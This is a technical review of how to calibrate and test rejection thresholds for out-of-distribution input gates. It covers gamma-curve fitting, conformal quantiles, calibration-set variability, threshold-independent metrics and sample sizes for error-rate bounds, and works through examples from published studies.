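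Dola and colleagues used CIFAR-10, their stand-in for invalid inputs, to choose the model as well as the threshold. They tried several VAE designs for house numbers and kept the one with the highest F-measure against CIFAR-10. They also avoided using CIFAR-10 as the valid set because of its likelihood problem with house numbers. An engineer whose valid images cause that problem can't solve it by switching datasets.

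Another possible search criterion is *detection error*, which *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports. It is the lowest misclassification probability when valid and invalid inputs are equally common. It doesn't depend on dataset size, but it assumes that half of all inputs are invalid, which is far from what most gates would face.

Another option is to cap the false rejection rate and maximise detection below the cap, which requires no assumption about the mix of valid and invalid inputs. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) did this with two models that label texts and can refuse those that fit no label. The cap was 5%, and the calibration sets contained only 40 to 140 texts. On new texts, the false rejection rate ranged from 1.3% to 5.8%, so it sometimes exceeded the cap. The models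 detected between 12.5% and 98.9% of the texts that fit no label, depending on the model and the task. The scores were the models' probabilities for "none of the labels", not densities, but density-based scores would face the same sampling problem.

### Fitting a curve to the errors on valid images

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed SelfOracle to warn a simulated self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions. SelfOracle needs no invalid images to set its threshold. It fits a smooth distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images and places the threshold so that a chosen share of the distribution lies above it.

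The distribution is a *gamma distribution*, which covers only positive values and has a longer tail on the right:

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here e is the mean squared reconstruction error, α is the curve's shape parameter (not an error rate), and β is its rate parameter. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Stocco and colleagues justify the choice by assuming that the error at each pixel is roughly normal with a mean of zero, so the sum of the squared errors approximately follows a gamma distribution. The argument is loose, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors and some images are harder to reconstruct than others. The main evidence for the gamma curve is how well it matches the histogram.

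Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the α and β under which the observed errors would be most probable. If ē is the average error, the best rate is β = α/ē. The shape then has to satisfy

ln α − ψ(α) = ln ē − average of ln e

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. This has no closed solution, but Newton's method finds α in a few steps.

In the published example, a gamma distribution fitted to a VAE's errors on driving images had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392. Its mean is 15/392, or 0.038, and its standard deviation is √15/392, or 0.010. A threshold of 0.056 leaves 5% of the distribution above it, and a threshold of 0.065 leaves 1%.

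The paper uses β as a rate in the density but as a *scale*, which is one divided by the rate, in the likelihood formula and its solution, β = ē/α. The value 392 makes sense only as a rate. As a scale, it would imply an average error of 5,880 and a 5% threshold of about 8,600, so the gate would accept everything. Software that takes a scale needs 1/392, or about 0.0026.

Stocco and colleagues checked the result on simulated laps in the same conditions as the training laps. The VAE version raised false alarms in 4.6% of the time windows, each about three seconds long, with a 5% target, and in 0.2% with a 1% target. A version with a convolutional autoencoder gave 2.2% and 0% for the same targets. They take this as confirmation of the gamma model, and the VAE's result is close to the target at 5%.

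At 1%, though, it is a fifth of what was intended. The test also checks the curve only indirectly, because the curve describes single frames, while the alarms used errors averaged over recent frames. Averaging smooths out isolated spikes, which makes false alarms rarer.

Fitting the curve to training images causes a different problem. An autoencoder may reconstruct those images better than new ones, which would make their errors too low and the threshold too strict. The gate would then reject more new valid images than planned. Fitting the curve to a separate calibration set avoids this.

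### The risk in the tail

A fitted curve can give a threshold for any false rejection rate, even one too small to measure in the data. Riccio and Tonella set SelfOracle's target at 0.01%. Of the 60,000 MNIST training images, only about six should lie beyond such a threshold. The fit depends mostly on the other 59,994, which provide little information about the curve's shape near the threshold.

Suppose the errors in the driving example really followed a lognormal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed) with the same mean and standard deviation as the fitted gamma curve. The two curves look similar on a histogram but differ in the tail.

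| Target false rejection rate | Threshold from the gamma curve | True rate if the errors are lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 0.044% |

If the target is to reject 5% of valid inputs, fitting the wrong curve hardly matters, and there is usually enough data to set the threshold without a curve. If the target is 0.01%, the wrong curve makes the gate reject more than four times as many valid inputs as planned. Real reconstruction errors could depart much further from the fitted curve, for instance if a small group of valid images, such as night scenes, is much harder to reconstruct than the rest.

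### Ranking against a calibration set

The simplest way to reject 5% of valid inputs is to sort the scores of a calibration set and put the threshold at the 95th percentile. *Conformal prediction*, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, adds a small correction. For n calibration scores and a target false rejection rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

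k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The gate refuses an input whose score is above this threshold. With 500 calibration images and a target of 5%, (501)(0.95) is 475.95, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score.

The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and the new valid input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The proof, given by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, takes only a few lines if no two scores are equal:

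1. Put the new valid input's score together with the n calibration scores and rank all n + 1 of them.
2. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. It is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or less, which has probability k/(n + 1).
4. Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the gate accepts the new input with probability at least 1 − α and refuses it with probability at most α.

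The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the generative model. With 500 images, the probability of a false rejection is 25/501, or 4.99%.

Without the correction, the threshold would be the 475th score and the probability 26/501, or 5.19%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain that the share of calibration scores above a threshold is a noisy estimate of the true rate, so the threshold has to be set for a slightly lower rate. The difference is trivial for 500 images but large for 20. With 20 images, the uncorrected threshold is the 19th score, which gives a false rejection probability of 9.5%, while the corrected threshold is the 20th score, which gives 4.8%.

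The same rule can be written using a *p-value*. To compute it, the gate counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new input's score, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It refuses the input if the result is α or less. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so very low targets need many images. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) gives the minimum number of images as 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a target of 5%, 99 for 1% and 9,999 for 0.01%. With fewer images, the conformal rule accepts every input, whereas a gamma fit still produces a threshold.

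Conformal thresholds also work for reconstruction error. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites recent work that treats a vehicle-network intrusion detector's reconstruction-error threshold as a conformal quantile. Engineers can do the same with a gate already in use, since they only need to score new calibration images.

### What belongs in the calibration set

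The score must be final before calibration starts. Otherwise the calibration images influence their own scores, which are then not comparable with the scores of new images. This applies to every part of the score, not just the neural network. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) presents a detector that combines several statistics by comparing each with its distribution on held-out valid data. To control the false rejection rate, it uses half of those data to build the combined score and the other half to set the threshold.

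Splitting the valid images leaves fewer for training the model and for setting the threshold, which is a problem when they are scarce. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe alternatives that train several models, each on a different part of the data, and score each image with a model that wasn't trained on it. These methods use the data more efficiently but don't give the same guarantee as a clean split.

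The calibration set should also contain each type of image in the proportion seen in use. *Defining Operational Conditions* removes duplicates from its reference data but sets the calibration data aside first, so that they keep their natural frequencies. If one type of valid image makes up half of all inputs in use but only a tenth of a deduplicated calibration set, the threshold will be set for the wrong mix of images.

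Invalid images in the calibration set make the gate accept more inputs, both valid and invalid. Suppose that 10 of the 500 images are invalid and have the highest scores. The 476th score then has only 14 valid scores above it instead of 24, and the expected false rejection rate drops from 5% to about 3%.

Repeated measurements are harder to handle. Five hundred consecutive video frames may show almost the same scene. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that time series generally violate exchangeability. Taking frames from many separate recordings helps, though frames from the same recording still resemble each other.

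Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the overall share of valid inputs that are rejected. If one camera supplies 5% of the valid inputs, a gate could reject all of them, accept those from every other camera, and still meet a 5% target. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating each group separately, so that each has its own threshold and guarantee. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026) applies this idea in particle physics. A normalizing flow scores the showers of particles that photons produce in a detector, and the gate compares each shower only with calibration showers of similar energy. Each group needs enough calibration data, which limits how many groups engineers can use.

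That study also distinguishes thresholds for use from thresholds for comparing scores. To compare scores fairly, it sets each threshold on the test photons themselves so that exactly 0.1% exceed it. According to the study, this threshold carries no guarantee. Benchmarks that report FPR95 commonly set thresholds in a similar way. These benchmarks measure how well a score ranks inputs, but a gate in use needs a threshold set before the test inputs arrive.

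### How much the true rate varies between calibration sets

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A hospital or car maker has only one, and the threshold it sets from that one has a fixed but unknown false rejection rate. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that the standard p-values can be systematically invalid for practitioners with "unlucky" calibration sets.

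The size of this variation is known exactly. For independent scores without ties, the true rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

true false rejection rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vladimir Vovk. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested it on images of house numbers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They divided about 530,000 spare images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold with a target rate of 10%, and estimated the true rate from the remaining images. The 53 rates varied around 10% almost exactly as the formula predicts.

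With 500 calibration images and a 5% target, the true share of valid inputs rejected follows a Beta(25, 476) distribution, with a mean of 4.99% and a standard deviation of 0.97 percentage points. Nine out of ten calibration sets give a true rate between about 3.5% and 6.7%, and 47% give a rate above the target. A gate that rejects 6% of valid inputs may therefore have been calibrated correctly.

Engineers who need more assurance can use a higher score as the threshold. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to guarantee an error rate for the particular calibration set in hand, with a chosen probability δ that the guarantee fails. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, taking the smallest k for which

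Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The k-th score is too low only if at least k calibration scores fall below the ideal threshold, and the sum is the probability that this happens. With 100 calibration scores, a target of 5% and δ = 10%, the rule gives the 99th score instead of the 96th.

The table applies both rules to larger sets, with the same target and the same δ.

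| Calibration images | Standard threshold | Average true rate | Standard deviation | Threshold for 90% confidence | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96th score | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 99th score | 2.0% |
| 500 | 476th score | 5.0% | 1.0 point | 482nd score | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 951st score | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 960th score | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,501st score | 5.0% | 0.2 points | 9,529th score | 4.7% |

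Requiring the extra confidence makes the gate more lenient, so it catches fewer invalid inputs. This effect is large with 100 calibration images and almost disappears with 10,000. With 100, the threshold has to be set to reject 2% of valid inputs to make it reasonably certain that the actual rate stays under 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 calibration points enough for most purposes, which seems reasonable for a 5% target. For a 0.1% target, that many would barely be enough to define a threshold.

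Both rules assume that engineers fix the target in advance. If they choose a threshold after comparing the results for several, they need a bound that holds for all of them at once. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses such a bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the target. For 500 images and δ = 10%, this adds 5.5 percentage points, so a threshold set for a 5% target is only guaranteed to keep the true rate below 10.5%, with 90% confidence. Bates and colleagues also derive bounds that hold for every threshold at once.

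### The detection rate remains unknown

None of the guarantees for valid inputs limits how many invalid inputs are accepted. A gate that scored each image with a random number would satisfy the conformal guarantee, but it would reject only 5% of invalid inputs, the same share as valid ones. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 would reject an even smaller share of house-number images.

False rejection rates alone can make a gate that catches nothing look better than one that catches most invalid inputs. *One-Sided Verification* gives an example, though its inputs are solutions to mathematics problems and its scores are votes by a language model. It calibrated two scores on the same 100 correct solutions, with the same 5% target and 90% confidence. The first score was the number of votes, out of 16, that rejected the whole solution. The calibrated rule was to refuse solutions with more than 16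 rejecting votes, which is impossible, so it refused none of the 50 correct test solutions and caught none of the 58 faulty ones. The second score was based on a search for specific errors, with votes on each one. It refused 2 of the 50 correct solutions and caught 45 of the 58 faulty ones.

The detection rate also depends on which invalid inputs arrive. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a 5% false rejection rate gives a threshold of 1.64, which rejects 91% of invalid inputs whose scores average 3 but only 26% of those whose scores average 1. Lowering the false rejection rate to 1% reduces these detection rates to 75% and 9%. An engineer with only valid inputs would see the same calibration scores whichever kind of invalid input later arrived, and so could not tell which detection rate to expect.

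For this reason, the stand-in images are more useful for measuring detection than for setting the threshold. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a gate for language-model services, calibrates the threshold on valid requests alone and then measures detection on separate streams of out-of-distribution requests. With this method, a poorly chosen stand-in set can still make the detection rate look too good, but it can't change how many valid inputs the gate refuses.

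## Testing a threshold on invalid inputs it was not tuned on

When engineers choose a threshold using one set of invalid images, its detection rate on that set, or on more images of the same kind, measures only how well it separates valid images from that kind of invalid image. In use, the system will receive invalid inputs unlike any that were collected. A fairer test uses kinds of invalid input that were not used to choose the threshold, with enough examples to measure the error rates.

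### A third set of images

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) proposed using three datasets: one of valid images, one of unfamiliar images for tuning the threshold, and another of unfamiliar images for testing it. They tested each method on all 308 compatible combinations of their datasets, with equal numbers of valid and unfamiliar images, so guessing would score 50%.

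A network trained to separate the valid images from the tuning images did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the last dataset. Methods with more adjustable parts tended to lose the most accuracy, which is consistent with overfitting to the tuning images.

The study included two density-based gates, each with a tuned threshold. One used the likelihood from PixelCNN++ and did worse than guessing in some settings, perhaps because of the same likelihood problem that affects house numbers. The other used an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It beat PixelCNN++ on every set of valid images and was nearly perfect when these were handwritten digits, but its accuracy dropped quickly on more complex images. Shafaei and colleagues found that it worked better when it refused images whose error was far from a central value in either direction, because some unfamiliar images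 had unusually low errors.

### Four ways to build the tuning set

Dang and colleagues measured how much it helps to know in advance what will go wrong. They built 24 monitors by combining three image datasets, two classifier networks and four scores. The monitors are designed to catch misclassified images, not invalid ones, and they use the classifier's final features or outputs instead of a generative model of the images. The study therefore provides evidence about choosing thresholds, but little about how well density scores work.

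Dang and colleagues tested each monitor on nine threats: three datasets of unfamiliar classes, three changes in appearance (brightening, pixelation and blur), and three attacks that alter pixels to cause errors. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four different sets and tested it on new images, which were half of the original test set and half of the images showing that threat.

| Tuning set | Result on the new images |
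|---|---|
| Valid images only | Better or worse than adding other threats, depending on the tuning measure |
| Valid images and the target threat | Best of the four |
| Valid images and the eight other threats | About the same as including all nine threats |
| Valid images and all nine threats | Worse than the target threat alone |

Knowing the threat helped only when its images were not mixed with many others. Dang and colleagues think images from the other eight threats diluted the known one. Some of those images looked strange but were classified correctly, while others looked ordinary but were misclassified, so the scores for correct and incorrect predictions spread out and overlapped.

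Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on valid images alone when engineers don't know the threat. This advice doesn't transfer directly to a gate against invalid inputs. Their monitor was meant to reject misclassified images, and the valid-only set contained some because the classifiers got between 7% and 27% of ordinary test images wrong. A valid-only set contains no invalid inputs, so engineers couldn't search for the threshold that best separates the two and would have to use a percentile or a fitted curve. When Dang and colleagues tried a percentile rule that accepted 95% of correct predictions, it rejected fewer correct predictions than a search did but missed more errors.

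The statistical tests behind these rankings treat 216 combinations of monitor and threat as separate cases, though they come from only six trained networks. The very small p-values, one of them 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, therefore probably overstate how certain the rankings are.

Dang and colleagues first searched for the threshold with the highest F-measure (F1). In 116 of 864 runs, the chosen threshold rejected every test image. This can happen when the monitor should reject most of the tuning examples. Suppose it should reject 80% of them. A threshold that catches 80% of those and rejects 10% of the rest has an F-measure of 0.877. Rejecting everything gives a precision of 80% and a detection rate of 100%, for an F-measure of 0.889, so the search selects a threshold that does that.

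They tried two remedies, which were repeating examples from the smaller group until the groups were roughly balanced, and maximising the *g-mean*, √(D(1 − R)), where D is the detection rate and R is the false rejection rate. A monitor that rejects everything has an R of 1, so its g-mean is zero whatever the proportions of the two groups. In the example, the useful monitor has a g-mean of 0.85. Across the experiments, the balanced F-measure gave stricter thresholds than the g-mean, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct predictions.

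### What 78% agreement hides

Riccio and Tonella tested density-based gates against human judgement of validity. The test images were new to both the F-measure gate and SelfOracle because they came from five programs that alter or create images to make a classifier fail. The programs were DeepXplore and DLFuzz; Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, which change the internal values of a generative model; and DeepJanus, which redraws digits from their outlines.

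The programs produced 1,080 images resembling handwritten digits, house numbers or ImageNet photographs. A group of 220 people judged the images, two people per image, and both agreed on 914 images. The published 78% agreement is the average of the results for each gate and dataset. Counting every image equally gives 70% for the F-measure gate and 81% for SelfOracle.

A gate that accepted everything would have scored 90%, because people judged 819 of the 914 images valid. Separating the two kinds of error gives a clearer picture:

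| Images | Invalid | Refused by F-measure gate | Refused by SelfOracle | Valid | Refused by F-measure gate | Refused by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore digits | 18 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| DLFuzz digits | 0 | – | – | 99 | 59 | 0 |
| DeepXplore house numbers | 16 | 10 | 0 | 52 | 31 | 1 |
| DeepJanus house numbers | 30 | 30 | 29 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All other images | 31 | 0 | 0 | 547 | 15 | 0 |
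| **Total** | **95** | **40** | **29** | **819** | **216** | **107** |

The F-measure gate detected 42% of the invalid images and refused 26% of the valid ones. SelfOracle detected 31% and refused 13%. These totals overstate how well the gates tell invalid images from valid ones, because in no row does either gate clearly refuse invalid images more often than valid ones. All 29 of SelfOracle's detections were house numbers from DeepJanus, and it refused all but one of that program's 76 images, valid or not. DeepJanus draws in black and white, so its images look very different from the colour photographs of house numbers in the training set. The F-measure gate made ten more detections, all among DeepXplore's house numbers, where it refused about 60% of both the valid and the invalid images.

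The engineers' target for SelfOracle was a false rejection rate of 0.01%, but the observed rate was over a thousand times higher. This shows that such a target is a poor guide to the false rejection rate on valid inputs that look unusual. It doesn't prove that the fitted curve was wrong, because the target applied to images like those in the training set, and the generated images were deliberately different.

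Two of the study's tables give conflicting results for DLFuzz's digits. In one, SelfOracle accepted 85 of the 100 images; in the other, it accepted all 99 on which people agreed. The F-measure gate accepted 37 of 100 in the first table and 40 of 99 in the second. These figures can't all be right, because people disagreed on just one image. If the lower acceptance figures are correct, SelfOracle refused at least 121 valid images instead of 107, and the F-measure gate at least 219 instead of 216. The main findings would still hold, but SelfOracle would no longer have a perfect record on DLFuzz's digits.

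The ImageNet results show why better tuning can't always fix a threshold. Both gates accepted all 70 images, including the six invalid ones. The F-measure gate used celebrity faces as stand-in invalid images, but a VAE trained on the varied ImageNet photographs reconstructed faces well too, so the scores of the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

Ghobari and colleagues add that image-comparison scores vary widely between datasets, so a threshold found on one may not work on another. They instead feed 13 measures into a classifier, have a person judge the uncertain cases, and retrain the classifier on those judgments. This method averaged 97% accuracy on two datasets. However, it compares each altered image with its original, and a deployed gate has no originals.

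### Why AUROC cannot validate a threshold

Most studies of detectors report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid input scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate at every possible threshold, so the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the gate actually uses. If a software update added the same large number to every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a gate with a fixed threshold would start to reject every input.

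An example from Dang and colleagues shows how much the threshold matters. They picked it because the tuning methods gave very different results, so it is not typical. One monitor, with an AUROC of 84.8%, faced images altered by one attack:

| Tuning set | Tuning measure | Errors caught | Correct predictions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images only | Balanced F-measure | 97% | 45% |
| Valid images and target threat | Balanced F-measure | 91% | 32% |
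| Valid images and other threats | Balanced F-measure | 94% | 35% |
| Valid images only | g-mean | 91% | 32% |
| Valid images and target threat | g-mean | 88% | 29% |
| Valid images and other threats | g-mean | 61% | 16% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because the scores are the same, so reporting it alone would not show whether the system misses 3% of errors or 39%.

Many benchmarks also report error rates at a threshold, but that threshold may change from one unfamiliar dataset to the next, whereas a deployed gate has only one. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) kept the threshold fixed across three unfamiliar datasets. The researchers tested ODIN, which uses a classifier's softmax probabilities, and SNGP, which uses distances between features, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images.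 They set one threshold to refuse 5% of familiar images and tuned another on CIFAR-100, which they left out of the final test.

| Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Miss rate, 5% threshold | Miss rate, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | SVHN | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
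| SNGP | LSUN | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

At the 5% threshold, ODIN missed 4% of one dataset and half of another. The tuned threshold missed far fewer images, but it caused ODIN to reject 19.6% of familiar images and SNGP to reject 16.2%. CIFAR-100 closely resembles CIFAR-10, so separating them required a strict threshold.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also proposed a metric that takes the threshold into account, the *area under the threshold curve* (AUTC). It requires scores between 0 and 1. Researchers plot the false rejection rate and the miss rate against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

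AUTC = ½ [∫₀¹ R(t) dt + ∫₀¹ M(t) dt]

R(t) is the false rejection rate at threshold t, and M(t) is the miss rate. The metric is 0 for a perfect detector that gives every valid input 0 and every invalid input 1, and 0.5 for a detector whose scores carry no information. Detectors with a wide gap between the scores of valid and invalid inputs do better on this metric, and a slightly misplaced threshold causes them few extra errors. AUROC does not measure the gap, so it is 100% whenever every invalid input scores above every valid one, even if the gap is tiny.

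The AUTC has a simple form that also exposes its weakness. The first area equals the average score of valid inputs, and the second equals one minus the average score of invalid inputs, so

AUTC = ½ [1 − (mean invalid score − mean valid score)]

Suppose one detector gives every valid input a score of 0.4 and every invalid input a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, and the AUTC is 0.4. Another detector gives 40% of valid inputs a score of 1 and the rest 0, and gives 40% of invalid inputs a score of 0 and the rest 1. Its AUTC is also 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects 40% of valid inputs and accepts 40% of invalid ones.

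Rescaling the scores also changes the AUTC, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. This is awkward for density-based gates because reconstruction error and negative log-likelihood have no natural upper limit, so engineers have to choose how to scale them to the range from 0 to 1. The AUTC can help engineers compare detectors, but it doesn't measure the error rates at the threshold they intend to use. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend also reporting those error rates, at one threshold that was not tuned on the test datasets.

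Some recent studies do this. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) describes a gate that detects counterfeit printed patterns by their reconstruction error. The paper sets the threshold using only genuine prints and reports the errors at that threshold separately from the AUROC. Timing can also matter. In reinforcement learning, Mittag and colleagues found that some detectors ranked normal and abnormal moments well, but their scores were slow to cross the calibrated threshold after something went wrong.

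### How many test inputs each error rate needs

The false rejection rate depends only on valid test inputs and the miss rate only on invalid ones, so each needs its own sample. If a test set has 10,000 valid images and 50 invalid ones, the estimate of the false rejection rate will be precise, but the estimate of the miss rate will still be based on only 50 images.

If a gate makes k errors on n independent inputs, the *exact binomial interval* gives the range of true error rates that fit the result. For 95% confidence, its upper limit p_U is the rate at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time:

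Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The lower limit is the error rate at which k or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time. *Confidence intervals*, from the engineering handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes this method for small samples and rare failures, where the usual normal approximation can be inaccurate. In its example, four of 20 items are defective, and the 90% interval for the defect rate runs from 7% to 40%.

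If a gate refuses 25 of 500 valid test images, the observed refusal rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 7.3%. If it refuses 500 of 10,000, the interval narrows to 4.6% to 5.4%. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the test set, not how much the true rate varies from one calibration set to another.

Misses need more thought, because a good gate may make none during the test. Engineers then usually want only an upper limit, and the calculation is short. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n invalid inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit

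p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for clinical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. If a gate catches all 300 invalid inputs in a test, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.99% on its miss rate, so the gate could still miss about one in 100. If it misses one of the 300, the limit rises to 1.6%.

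Engineers need to test 59 invalid inputs without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to false rejections, so confirming SelfOracle's target of 0.01% would require testing about 30,000 valid images without a rejection, three times the size of the MNIST test set.

The smallest possible test is hard to pass. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half what a 1% limit allows, has only a 22% chance of rejecting all 299 invalid inputs in the test. A larger test can allow some misses and give the same assurance. With 1,693 invalid inputs, engineers can accept up to ten misses, and the same gate passes about 77% of the time. They have to fix the number of inputs in advance, because adding more until the result looks good would invalidate the calculation.

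### Repeated images from one source

The binomial formulas assume independent inputs. Ten frames from one recording, or ten scans of one patient, are likely to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than ten images from different sources. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that in language-model tests, a group of perfectly correlated results counts as a single observation.

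Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of inputs from each source. The *intraclass correlation* ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. Dividing the number of inputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked this formula on mathematics questions for language models. Many of the questions were variants of the same template with different details. When each of 100 questions came from a different template, the score's standard deviation across random draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it rose to 9.2 points. Ordinary error calculations, which ignore templates, give about 3.4 points for the second case. Multiplying this by the square root of the design effect, with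 ρ estimated as 0.74 from other questions, gives 9.4 points, close to the observed 9.2.

For 300 invalid inputs and no misses, putting the effective sample size into the formula for the upper limit gives these approximate values:

| Sources | Inputs from each | ρ | Effective sample size | Upper limit on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | – | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
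| 30 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

If a test has no misses, you can't tell which of the last three rows applies, because every source gave the same result. Even when there are some misses, a few sources are not enough to show how much sources differ. Qiu tried resampling whole templates or software repositories, a common way to calculate intervals for grouped data. The intervals were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, but they did so 85% of the time with ten templates and never with one repository. Estimating ρ from earlier tests is better. If there are none, the cautious choice is to count each source once.

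Engineers have to know where each image came from. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists*, a study of dental X-rays, resampled whole patients to calculate its confidence intervals. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum-Aided Vision Enhancer* had to treat every image as independent because its data no longer linked images to patients, and it warns that its intervals don't account for images that came from the same patient.

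Source labels also keep near-copies of tuning images out of the test. Qiu first split the questions by template within each difficulty level, but later found that most of the original questions behind the tuning templates were also in the test set, at another level. Splitting by original question fixed this.

Riccio and Tonella's images also share starting points. The programs started every digit and house number from a five, and every ImageNet picture from a pizza. The F-measure gate detected 30 out of 30 house numbers from DeepJanus. If those images were independent, its miss rate would be at most 9.5%, but that limit would apply only to altered fives, because the study altered no other digit.

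### Separate results for each type of invalid input

An overall detection rate depends on the mix of invalid input types in the test. SelfOracle caught 29 of 30 invalid house numbers from DeepJanus and none of the other 65 invalid images, or 31% overall. With the same detection rate for each type, it would have caught 87% if DeepJanus's house numbers had made up 90% of the invalid images, and about 10% if they had made up 10%.

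Reporting each type separately avoids this but requires more data. Suppose the 300 invalid inputs consist of 50 from each of six types, and the gate misses none. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 5.8% for any one type, compared with 1% for the whole pool. For 95% confidence that all six limits hold at once, engineers can divide the 5% chance of error equally among the types, which raises each limit to 9.1%. The 1% limit applies in use only if invalid inputs arrive in the same mix as in the test.

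The separate results should also show how the gate handles an unexpected type of invalid input. If engineers used invalid examples to set the threshold, they can leave out one type, tune on the others, test on the omitted type, and repeat this for each type. The worst result deserves as much attention as the average, since a new type may resemble the hardest one. A threshold set from valid inputs alone doesn't need this rotation, because no invalid type was used to set it. But if engineers use the test results to change the encoder, the code size or the threshold, the test images become tuning images, and the revised gate needs a test on types that weren't used to make the changes.

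## How the rate of invalid inputs changes what the errors mean

Rejection precision and the accepted-invalid share show how far operators can trust a gate's rejections and acceptances. Both depend on π, the share of arriving inputs that are invalid, so they can change even if valid and invalid inputs each look exactly as they did in validation.

### Bayes' rule for a gate

Let R be the false rejection rate, D the detection rate and M = 1 − D the miss rate. A share πD of all arrivals is invalid and refused, and a share (1 − π)R is valid and refused. Together they make up the total rejection volume V, and the other two quantities follow by Bayes' rule:

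V = πD + (1 − π)R

rejection precision = πD / V

accepted-invalid share = πM / (1 − V)

R and D don't change with the rate of invalid inputs, because each depends on the scores of only one kind of input. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) makes the same observation about classifiers in general.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, 2019) shows that precision depends on the share of positive examples by deleting a random half of them. If half of the invalid images were removed from the earlier table of 1,000, the gate would reject 47 of the remaining 50, still 94%. It would also still reject 22 valid images, so precision would drop from 81% to 68%.

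The formula for precision is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of invalid to valid inputs. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, also works with this ratio. Among refused inputs, the odds are

(D / R) × π / (1 − π)

A refusal therefore multiplies the odds that an input is invalid by D/R, whatever the odds were before.

### One gate at four rates

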